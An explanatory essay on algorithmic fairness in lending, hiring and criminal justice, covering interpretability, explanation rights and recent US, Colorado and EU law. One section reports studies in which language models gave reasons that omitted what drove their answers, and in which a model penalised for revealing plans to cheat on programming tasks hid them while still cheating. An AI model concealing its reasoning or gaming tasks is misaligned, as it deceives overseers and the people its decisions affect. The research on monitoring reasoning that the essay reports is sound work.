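Sceptics object that the search for a less discriminatory model might never end. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when a firm can stop. The firm decides how much training another model costs and how much it would pay for a given reduction in disparity. If a model costs $100 to train and a reduction of one percentage point is worth $5,000, the firm can stop once it expects the next model to reduce the disparity by less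 than 0.02 percentage points. The paper's method gives an upper limit on that expected reduction that is correct with high probability, and the firm could show this limit to a court.

In tests on public credit and housing data, the gains from retraining differed considerably between datasets and types of model. After about 60 models, each new one brought gains of only hundredths of a per cent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

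A firm can therefore stop retraining fairly soon. Hays and colleagues describe retraining as one part of a wider search that could also cover the choice of inputs. But an equally accurate alternative is not always available. In the worked example, the court knows everyone's exact risk, and any departure from the best rule adds errors. Multiplicity helps because real models are uncertain about many people, so it helps less as predictions get closer to the truth.

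A model that looks less discriminatory on old data may fail on new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* how easily someone could produce a worthless alternative. A rule that memorises the right answer for everyone in the firm's training data and accepts everyone in a second dataset has perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second, but no employer could use it. They conclude that a court must look beyond measured performance and consider whether the proposed model is reasonable, for instance whether it is much more complex than the original.

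They also prove that finding a less discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but argue that this is unlikely to prevent useful searches. In their tests on real data, randomly generated alternatives sometimes reduced disparity among new cases without compromising the firm's goals. This is good evidence for requiring firms to search for such alternatives, though it doesn't show that they will always find one.

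### Making some worse off and nobody better

A court can also equalise false positive rates by jailing 20 more low-risk people from group B, as in the fourth rule of the worked example. Sixteen of them would have stayed out of trouble, and nobody in group A spends less time in jail. This raises what philosophers, following Derek Parfit, call the *levelling-down objection*. If equality is valuable in itself, then harming the better-off group is an improvement in one respect even when it helps no one, and many people find that absurd.

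The frontier shows when a designer might face this choice. Liang and colleagues call a model's inputs *group-balanced* if each group's best rule gives that group a lower error rate than the other group. With such inputs, a change that raises both groups' errors is never justified, even for an egalitarian, because some other rule would do better.

The inputs are *group-skewed* if one group has lower errors even under the rule that is most accurate for the other. This could happen if a hospital keeps more accurate records of rich patients than of poor ones. Some rules on the frontier then narrow the gap by making diagnosis less accurate for both groups. If the rule can also use group membership, every rule on the frontier already gives the worse-off group its lowest possible error rate, and the only way to narrow the gap further is to make more mistakes about the better-off group.

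A defender of equality can reply that if needless detention were as common in group B as in group A, more voters might demand a better system. But this defends levelling down as a means to reform, and the people jailed in the meantime have done nothing to deserve it.

The objection does not apply to every fairness requirement. Releasing people from group A also equalises the rates, and it helps 13 people who would otherwise be jailed for no good reason. A court could rule out levelling down by requiring that no group's false positive rate rise, and then decide whether to accept the additional rearrests.

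Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest reducing the conflict, for example by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them, which makes each mistake less harmful. They also recommend collecting more data. Suppose better information showed that half of the 50 riskier people in group A had a risk of 80 per cent and the other half 40 per cent. The court could then release the lower-risk half, which would cut total errors from 54 to 49 and shrink the gap in false positive rates from 22 percentage points to about 3.

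## What transparency costs, and what it buys

The court in the last example did better because it knew more about each defendant. But a model that uses more information is usually harder to understand, and the people it assesses may be unable to learn why it reached its decision. Critics often respond by demanding transparency, a word they use for several different things.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman called Marta a loan because of a model's output. The bank could publish how the model works, including its rules and the data it learned from. It could use an *interpretable* model, which lets a person trace how the facts in Marta's file led to the refusal. Or it could give her reasons she can contest, such as by writing to her that it refused the loan because of her debts. If the bank's records still include a debt she has repaid, she can then prove the mistake.

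A bank can do any one of these without the others. It could publish a neural network with millions of weights, and nobody could follow the calculation. It could also keep a short rule secret, or send Marta a plausible letter whose reasons had nothing to do with her score.

### Whether understandable models are less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, finds that simple and complicated models usually perform about equally well when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income and debts. Engineers often assume that an interpretable model must be less accurate than a *black box*, a model that is too complicated to follow or kept secret by its owner, but Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off always exists.

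The best-known example is a rival to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. A program that searches for short lists of rules produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for three kinds of people:

- men aged 18 to 20
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everybody else, and its error rates in Broward County were similar to those of COMPAS. Short rules also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

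Anyone can see what to object to in these rules. The model flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not a woman of the same age with no record, which could count as disparate treatment. The formula for COMPAS is a trade secret, so a defendant can't examine it in the same way. According to Rudin, COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't allow for it.

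Matching COMPAS is a low bar, however, because experts designed it without standard machine learning. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared interpretable models with modern black boxes on two public datasets. The models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The researchers assumed that schools could tutor only a quarter of the students and tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured how often each model was right about the quarter it scored highest.

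| Task and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, all predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Students, top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, all predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, top quarter | 85% | 78% |

With the interpretable model, 22 of every 100 inspections would go to houses below the threshold, compared with 15 for the black box. This is the only difference that would matter to an assessor, and overall accuracy does not show it. The tie on the student data may overstate how well simple models compare, because the data included absences and failures from the year the models were predicting, which made the task easier.

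Babic and Cohen argue in *Algorithmic Explainability* (2023) that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that institutions should face the choice openly. The network that read knee X-rays supports them. It found signs of pain that the standard grades missed, but its developers could not say what those signs were. More recent evidence from admissions favours Rudin. Isley and colleagues' rubric model chose better classes than a model that used opaque embeddings, although a language model had filled in the rubric, so part of the process was still opaque.

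Rudin, Babic and Cohen all reject the popular compromise of keeping the black box and building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model's predictions match the first's 90 per cent of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten. Even when the predictions match, the two models may use different facts. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. The second model could match its predictions by using race, and a defendant would then hear, falsely, that the black box had flagged him for being black.

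Interpretable models don't always help the people who use them. Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property, and showed each of them one black box and one interpretable model. Participants tried to predict a model's output and name the feature that most influenced it. On average they did no better with the interpretable models, which they found more confusing. Those shown a decision tree often named the feature at the top of the diagram even if another mattered more.

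An employer should therefore not assume that a diagram will help a busy official. But participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and none had to find a fault in a model. Rudin wants interpretable models largely because they let experts find such faults. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms could.

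### How a simple rule can be less fair

Simplicity can also make a rule less fair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain assumptions, any simple rule for selecting people can be replaced by a more complicated one that is both more accurate and more equitable. They measure accuracy by the average quality of the people selected and equity by the share of them who come from a disadvantaged group.

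Suppose a bank receives loan applications from 100 people in an advantaged group and 100 in a disadvantaged one. People with the same income and savings are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have high incomes or good savings.

| Applicant's file | Would repay | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, good savings | 95% | 40 | 10 |
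| High income, poor savings | 75% | 30 | 15 |
| Low income, good savings | 65% | 15 | 15 |
| Low income, poor savings | 35% | 15 | 60 |

To keep its rule simple, the bank looks only at income, so it can't tell the 95 high-income applicants apart. If it has money for ten loans and picks ten of these applicants at random, it can expect about 8.6 to repay and 2.6 to come from the disadvantaged group. If it instead lent to the ten disadvantaged applicants who have both a high income and good savings, it could expect 9.5 to repay.

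The general proof uses the same idea. A simple rule puts people with different prospects into one category and treats them all as average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that one can always improve the rule by splitting a category, either to move forward disadvantaged people whose prospects are better than the category's average or to move back advantaged people whose prospects are worse.

They also prove that simplifying gives the bank a reason to discriminate. Among high-income applicants, 86 per cent of the advantaged group and 83 per cent of the disadvantaged group would repay, because more of the advantaged group have good savings. A bank that ignores savings can therefore improve its predictions by favouring the advantaged group. If it looked at savings, knowing an applicant's group would not improve its predictions further. Something similar may have happened when US localities stopped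 employers from asking about criminal records. Agan and Starr, whom Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, found in a field experiment that racial gaps in callbacks then grew, perhaps because employers used race to guess who had a record.

The theorem does not show that complicated models are fairer in general. If the bank used both income and savings but ignored group membership, it would pick its ten borrowers from the top row of the table. It could again expect 9.5 to repay, but only two would come from the disadvantaged group, fewer than under the simple rule. The replacement that did better on both counts used group membership, and using it could be disparate treatment if the groups were races.

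The theorem also assumes that the detailed scores are correct. When labels are biased, more detail can make a model worse, as it did when Isley and colleagues added embeddings to their rubric. The theorem also applies only to rules that group different people together. A short formula could be easy to follow and still give each different file its own score.

### Whether to ask more of machines than of people

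If a human loan officer had refused Marta, she would not have known exactly why. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. People can give reasons for their decisions, but they are often mistaken about what moved them and invent a justification afterwards. The paper quotes a researcher who observes that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven, dishevelled one. An officer is unlikely to give appearance as the reason for a refusal, just as the judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy.

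Zerilli and colleagues still think people should have a right to an explanation. They want it to be the kind people give one another, which explains behaviour by beliefs, desires and reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the *intentional stance*. On this view, the bank should tell Marta that it considered her debts too high for her income, and need not describe the layers of its neural network.

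Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the case of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. Described in terms of beliefs and reasons, the aircraft's stability system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to push its nose down. That description omits the facts engineers most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on one sensor and that the sensor had failed.

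Günther and Kasirzadeh give two general reasons for a stricter standard for algorithms than for people. Both sides accept that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made, and the design of most algorithms is easier to inspect than the workings of a brain. People also choose how to design an algorithm and can change it, so they bear more responsibility for what it does than for what another person decides. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the stricter standard as a default and accept that it might give way if it kept a powerful but opaque system from being useful.

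Some psychologists, whose work is reported in The Psychologist, argue that stricter standards for algorithms could harm social welfare when those algorithms are more accurate than people. This argument depends on the algorithm being more accurate, which its owner would have to show for each use.

The two sides partly have different audiences in mind. Marta needs reasons she can act on, and the kind of explanation people give each other can provide them. An engineer who wants to know why the bank wrongly refused a thousand people needs to see the model's design. Scale is another reason to ask more of machines, because a faulty model can affect applicants at every branch, while a prejudiced officer affects only the people whose files they read.

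### The moral case for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that institutions owe people explanations as a matter of justice. She bases this on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to look after their own interests when dealing with an institution that has power over their lives. If Marta knows the bank's rules before she applies, she can decide whether to pay off a debt first, and if she later learns how the bank applied them, she can point out a mistake or object to the rules themselves. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* raises a related moral concern about unexplained decisions, based on personal autonomy.

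By this standard, some true explanations are inadequate. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. The bank might tell Marta that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This helps her plan, but it doesn't tell her whether her postcode also counted against her, so she may never learn that she has grounds to object. Rudin adds that the smallest change may differ from person to person, since paying off $1,000 could be easy for one applicant and impossible for another.

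An agency can give reasons for a decision without publishing the whole model. An article on Verfassungsblog argues that public agencies should explain decisions made with AI in the same way as any other decision. The agency then remains fully responsible for the result, and the person affected can question it in ordinary language. But the official who answers must know what the decision was based on, which is difficult if the model is a black box.

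Banks may object that applicants will exploit any rule they can see. Rudin replies that a well-designed rule rewards real improvement, so a customer who raises her credit score should also become a safer borrower. This is true of paying off debts but not of signs that people can easily imitate, like the wording that won higher scores for CVs written by ChatGPT.

The harder objection is that giving Marta an explanation may harm other applicants. If an interpretable model makes more mistakes, the bank will wrongly refuse people whom a black box would have accepted. Vredenburgh shows why explanations matter, but does not settle how many extra mistakes they justify. For cases without this conflict, Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box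 to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A bank's customers could then at least see whether the black box was more accurate.

### Algorithms as detectors of discrimination

Even a good explanation of one refusal may not reveal discrimination, which often shows only when someone compares cases. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that this comparison should be easier with an algorithm than with a person. An investigator can rerun the model on Marta's file with one detail changed and see whether the decision changes. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send thousands of invented CVs to make the same comparison with human recruiters.

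Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the *screener*, which scores applicants, from the *trainer*, which builds the screener using past data. People choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training data. After that, a standard training procedure largely determines the screener, so an investigator should look for discrimination in those choices.

Those choices leave evidence. Suppose an employer trains its model to predict punctuality because it wants to exclude a group whose members tend to live further away, and tells a court that it values punctuality above everything else. Years of performance reviews and promotions may contradict that claim. An investigator could also train another model on the same data. If the new model predicts punctuality much better than the employer's, the employer may have deliberately weakened its own.

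Changing one detail at a time cannot catch every bias. If a model never receives an applicant's race, testers cannot change it, but the model may still use neighbourhood or school as a proxy. Reading the model's rules may not be enough either, since Amsterdam's developers found the bias in their explainable model by counting its mistakes.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for such cases that works for both people and algorithms. It looks for decisions that favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended this or considered group membership. The bank's test would compare applicants who are equally likely to repay. If the bank refused more people from one neighbourhood, it could not use their postcodes to justify the gap. But the bank can only observe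 repayment by people it lent to, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

All these methods require access that outsiders often lack. If a bank replaces its model every month and keeps no copies, Marta's lawyer will have nothing to test. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make organisations store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and let others examine and experiment with them. They warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Sunstein (2020) and his co-authors also say the benefit depends on changes to law and regulation.

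### Whether a language model's reasons are the real ones

A bank that uses a language model to assess applications can also ask it to write the refusal letter. The letter will probably be clear and polite, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the decision.

Turpin and colleagues showed this problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and they wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. On questions about social groups, the models sometimes gave stereotyped answers and offered other reasons for them.

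Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to questions and examined cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures don't show how often current models make such omissions.

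Training can also make written reasons less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to keep such plans out of its written reasoning but often still cheated. They advise developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning.

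Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

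A bank could do the same thing deliberately. If regulators punished it whenever its model wrote down a forbidden reason, the bank could train the model to stop writing such reasons. Its records would then look better even if the model still discriminated.

An investigator can check a stated reason against the model's decisions. If the letter cites Marta's debts, the investigator can reduce the debts in her file and see whether the model approves the loan, then restore them and change only her name. A language model may give different answers to the same file, so the investigator would need to run each version many times. This would be hard to do with a human loan officer, who would soon recognise the file.

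## Which tradeoffs the public and the law accept

A bank that chooses an accurate model it can't explain over a slightly less accurate one it can explain makes that choice for its customers. Researchers have asked members of the public what they would choose, and legislators and regulators have written some of these choices into law.

### What people say they want

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues questioned 2,475 people in seven studies for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), before chatbots came into wide use. In the first study, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for the AI in each to be explainable, even if it was accurate. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings showed no clear difference between AI that made the decision and AI that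 only advised a person. Representative samples in the United States and Britain later gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68.

The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of resources in decisions such as who gets a vaccine or a standby seat on a flight. High stakes raised the average rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49. Another group rated models that were between 60 and 90 per cent accurate, and considered explanations important at every level of accuracy.

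In the last two studies, participants traded accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average answer favoured accuracy, both among 112 people and in a representative sample of 1,344. People favoured accuracy more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, although they had cared most about explanations under the same conditions. These differences were tiny in the larger study.

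The overall preference for accuracy was also modest. The average answers were 0.36 and 0.32 points from the midpoint, and individual answers typically varied by about 1.4 points, judging from the study's statistics, so a large minority probably preferred the explainable system. The wording may also have favored accuracy, since few people would want a parole system that is "not at all accurate". Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy by the number of mistakes may have inflated its appeal.

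People who had longer to think gave answers that varied more with how the AI was used. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days and voted on three AI systems in four scenarios. The jurors favoured accuracy in health care. In the other scenarios they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations help people learn and do better next time. Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, but their votes suggest that averaging opinions across many uses of AI hides differences between those uses.

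Both projects tested the tradeoff between accuracy and explanation, but neither covered fairness between groups. People who would give up an explanation for a more accurate diagnosis would not necessarily accept a higher false positive rate for their own ethnic group.

### What people do, and how they feel after losing

People's behaviour does not always match their survey answers. In the hiring experiments, many applicants dropped out rather than record an interview alone, yet when PSG offered applicants a choice, most picked its AI interviewer. They may have done so mainly to get an early appointment, and they were choosing only who would interview them, not who would make the hiring decision.

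People may judge a system differently after it has refused them. Nussberger and colleagues deliberately left the outcome out of their scenarios, so their participants judged a system before it had done anything to them. A refused applicant may care much less about a model's average accuracy and much more about whether it was wrong in their case. Researchers could test this by letting applicants choose between a human and a model, telling them the decision, and then asking whether they would choose the same way again.

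### The US retreat from disparate impact

US employment law has long dealt with a different tradeoff, between an employer's freedom to choose its own tests and equal opportunity for the groups who take them. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the traditional procedure for a disparate impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act:

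1. The applicants show that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The procedure permits unequal results when the employer has a good reason for them and no better option. It is particularly important for algorithms because it does not require proof of intent. The health program that predicted costs instead of illness, for example, did not use race, and its designers apparently meant no harm to Black patients.

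In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Federal agencies have since rewritten their rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule, effective 21 July 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) calls this the first time in nearly 50 years that the bureau has taken that position.

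Other agencies changed their rules under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor have issued final rules that limit Title VI to intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the health department has followed, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). A hospital that used the cost-predicting program today would be less likely to face federal enforcement under Title VI, unless officials found evidence of intent.

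On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also proposed a much narrower reading of Title VII. An employer would need to show only that its practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that served the employer equally well.

Under the last condition, an employer might have to replace a model that is off the fairness-accuracy frontier, because a fairer and equally accurate one exists, but an employer whose model is on the frontier would never have to give up accuracy for fairness. Equally accurate alternatives often exist, a phenomenon called model multiplicity, but a rejected applicant would have to find one without the employer's data.

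The office's constitutional argument is that liability for statistical disparities alone pressures employers to make decisions based on race. An employer afraid of a lawsuit might aim for equal selection rates, which would be disparate treatment of the people it passed over. The Democratic congressman Scott (2026) had argued months earlier, in a January letter to the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), that the law prohibits disparate impact and that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld such claims. The pressure on employers is real, but the traditional procedure already limits it, because an employer can keep a test with unequal results if it has a sound reason and no better alternative.

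The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. The EEOC also plans to withdraw the employee selection guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, though Ogletree Deakins notes that the commission's published agenda does not change existing law. Private plaintiffs can still challenge hiring tools, and Seyfarth Shaw sees an opportunity for them in the commission's withdrawal. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to the fair housing group NFHA (2026). An applicant rejected by a biased model can therefore still sue, but may not get help from federal agencies.

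### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires disclosure. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has compared its results by sex and race within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' results, so a tool with a large disparity can still comply. The law relies on embarrassment or lawsuits using the published figures to press employers to reduce disparities.

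Colorado's 2024 AI Act required organisations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act, and a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, before it had taken effect. On 14 May the governor signed a less demanding replacement, which had passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, according to LawFuel. The sponsor of both laws told CBS News (2026), "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time." Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation and notes that organisations no longer have to assess a system's impact.

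The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with some exemptions. Organisations must tell people that they use automated technology in these decisions. If the technology materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played.

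Suppose Marta applied for her loan in Colorado in 2027, and the bank's model counted the debt she had already repaid. She could ask the bank to correct the record, but the law's duty to correct does not cover predictions or scores. She could also request a review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the original evidence and does not simply defer to the model. These requirements directly address automation bias, but the bank must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

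If the bank ignored her, she could not sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year and assumed it would take two-fifths of one employee's time. Colorado has largely replaced a duty to look for discrimination with a duty to tell people about the AI system, though its existing discrimination laws still apply. The new law also voids any contract that shifts a developer's or user's liability for its own discrimination onto the other.

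### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement as high-risk. It will require providers, the organisations that develop these systems, to deal with bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency, but it does not specify which measure of fairness they should equalise. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the delay was needed because technical standards were missing and governments had not set up national authorities in time. A provider that puts a hiring tool on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design.

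The same regulation changed the balance between privacy and fairness. A bank cannot find out whether its model wrongly refuses more people of one ethnic origin unless it knows, or can estimate, the applicants' origins. European law restricts the use of such data because governments and companies could misuse it. EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now lets organisations process it to detect and correct bias if they meet six conditions:

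- no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job
- technical limits prevent reuse, and security is up to date
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it
- no other party receives or sees the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary

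Before the change, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. It now extends to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The article explicitly does not oblige this wider group to look for bias. European data protection authorities had urged legislators to keep the exception narrow, according to the National Law Review.

Because of the fourth condition, an outside investigator cannot simply ask for the data and repeat the test. Journalists in Amsterdam got around a similar difficulty by having the city run tests for them, but this works only when the organisation cooperates. Organisations that would rather not know whether their systems are biased can also avoid finding out for now. They are already allowed to check for bias using sensitive data, but the high-risk rules that would require providers to do so are more than a year away.

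An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits automation itself. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. There are exceptions for some contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that the law gives no guidance on what counts as a significant effect or how to judge the quality of a human review. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the right harder to avoid by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The National Bar Council of Attorneys-at-Law's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

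The word "solely" still gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada, outside the GDPR's reach, to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits. A human referee would check each draft, and the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed with the draft would just sign it, but one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Every ruling would legally have a human author, but the referee would have a good reason not to object and 36 times as many cases to consider each working day.

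### Whether people have a right to a human decision

The GDPR assumes that a human decision is worth protecting. One version of the argument for such a right is:

1. Institutions owe people affected by serious decisions an accurate result, attention to their circumstances and respect for their dignity.
2. Only a human decision-maker can provide all of these.
3. Institutions must guarantee what they owe.
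4. Therefore people have a right to a human decision.

The legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right. As The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the article, the case against the right proceeds by elimination:

1. A right to a human decision needs a justification.
2. Each of the possible justifications fails.
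3. People should instead have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Accuracy is the weakest justification for having a human decide, because formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. A stronger one is that a human can attend to individual circumstances. A caseworker who met the amputee would have noticed what the form left out, although a referee with only the file and five minutes to read it would probably have missed it too.

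Objections based on dignity are harder to dismiss. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which are easy to overlook when we focus only on how flawed humans are. A family whose child is taken away because of a false positive may reasonably want a person to have looked at their case and taken responsibility, which better accuracy in other cases does not give them. Huq's conclusion also depends on what "better" means, and people who disagree about fairness will define it differently.

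A right to have a person make the first decision protects dignity, but it can lead to many more mistakes when a model is more accurate. Suppose a welfare office handles 1,000 claims, of which caseworkers would wrongly refuse 120 and a model would wrongly refuse 80. Guaranteeing everyone a human decision would wrongly deny benefits to 40 more people. If the office instead uses the model and lets people appeal to a person, 60 of the 80 might appeal, along with 40 people whom the model rightly refused. If reviewers correct 40 of the mistakes and wrongly reverse 4 of the correct refusals, 44 errors remain.

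The result depends on reviewers looking at new evidence. If they defer to the model, all 80 errors remain. If they are prejudiced, they may help some groups more than others, much as New York's judges reintroduced a racial gap that the release tool had nearly removed. People who lack time or confidence may also never appeal. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for the whole system. This seems the best way to keep what is sound in the argument for human decisions, provided that somebody also checks the model's errors among people who do not appeal.

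In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European right has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, and argues that the law should not rely on a human in the loop alone to protect people's agency. That verdict is fair where a person merely signs off on an automated decision, but it is harsh on a right that at least gives refused applicants someone to write to.

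### Who should choose

The strongest argument for leaving the choice to legislatures is that it is political. A court that equalises false positive rates may spare some defendants a needless stay in jail and expose other people to more crime. No expert can calculate whether that tradeoff is justified, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. But legislators often write one rule for very different uses, before anyone knows how to comply with it. Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI because it lacked standards for complying with them.

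Agencies can be more specific. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues against one set of rules for all AI, because different values are at stake in different sectors. The British jurors' votes support this, since the jurors wanted a different balance in health care than elsewhere. Agencies also have staff who can study a model, but the agencies are less accountable. The consumer bureau received about 64,500 comments on its credit rule, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The Justice Department took no public comments on its Title VI rule, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

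Vendors know the most about which tradeoffs are possible. A company that sells hiring software can train many models, compare their accuracy and disparities, and correct a fault for every customer at once. But its customers are employers, not the applicants harmed by its errors.

The people affected have the most at stake and may raise questions that designers do not, as Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients did when it asked the city to drop its model. But affected people's interests also conflict. Defendants and future victims of crime would weigh a false positive differently, and applicants whom a new model would help may not know it would help them.

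Vendors could report what each group would lose under each option, which they are best placed to know, without deciding which losses are acceptable. Legislatures could set limits that no agency or company may cross. Within those limits, agencies could choose a tradeoff for each sector after hearing from the people affected, early enough for their objections to stop a project. Where the law requires none of this, vendors and their customers choose the tradeoff by default when they pick a label and set a threshold.
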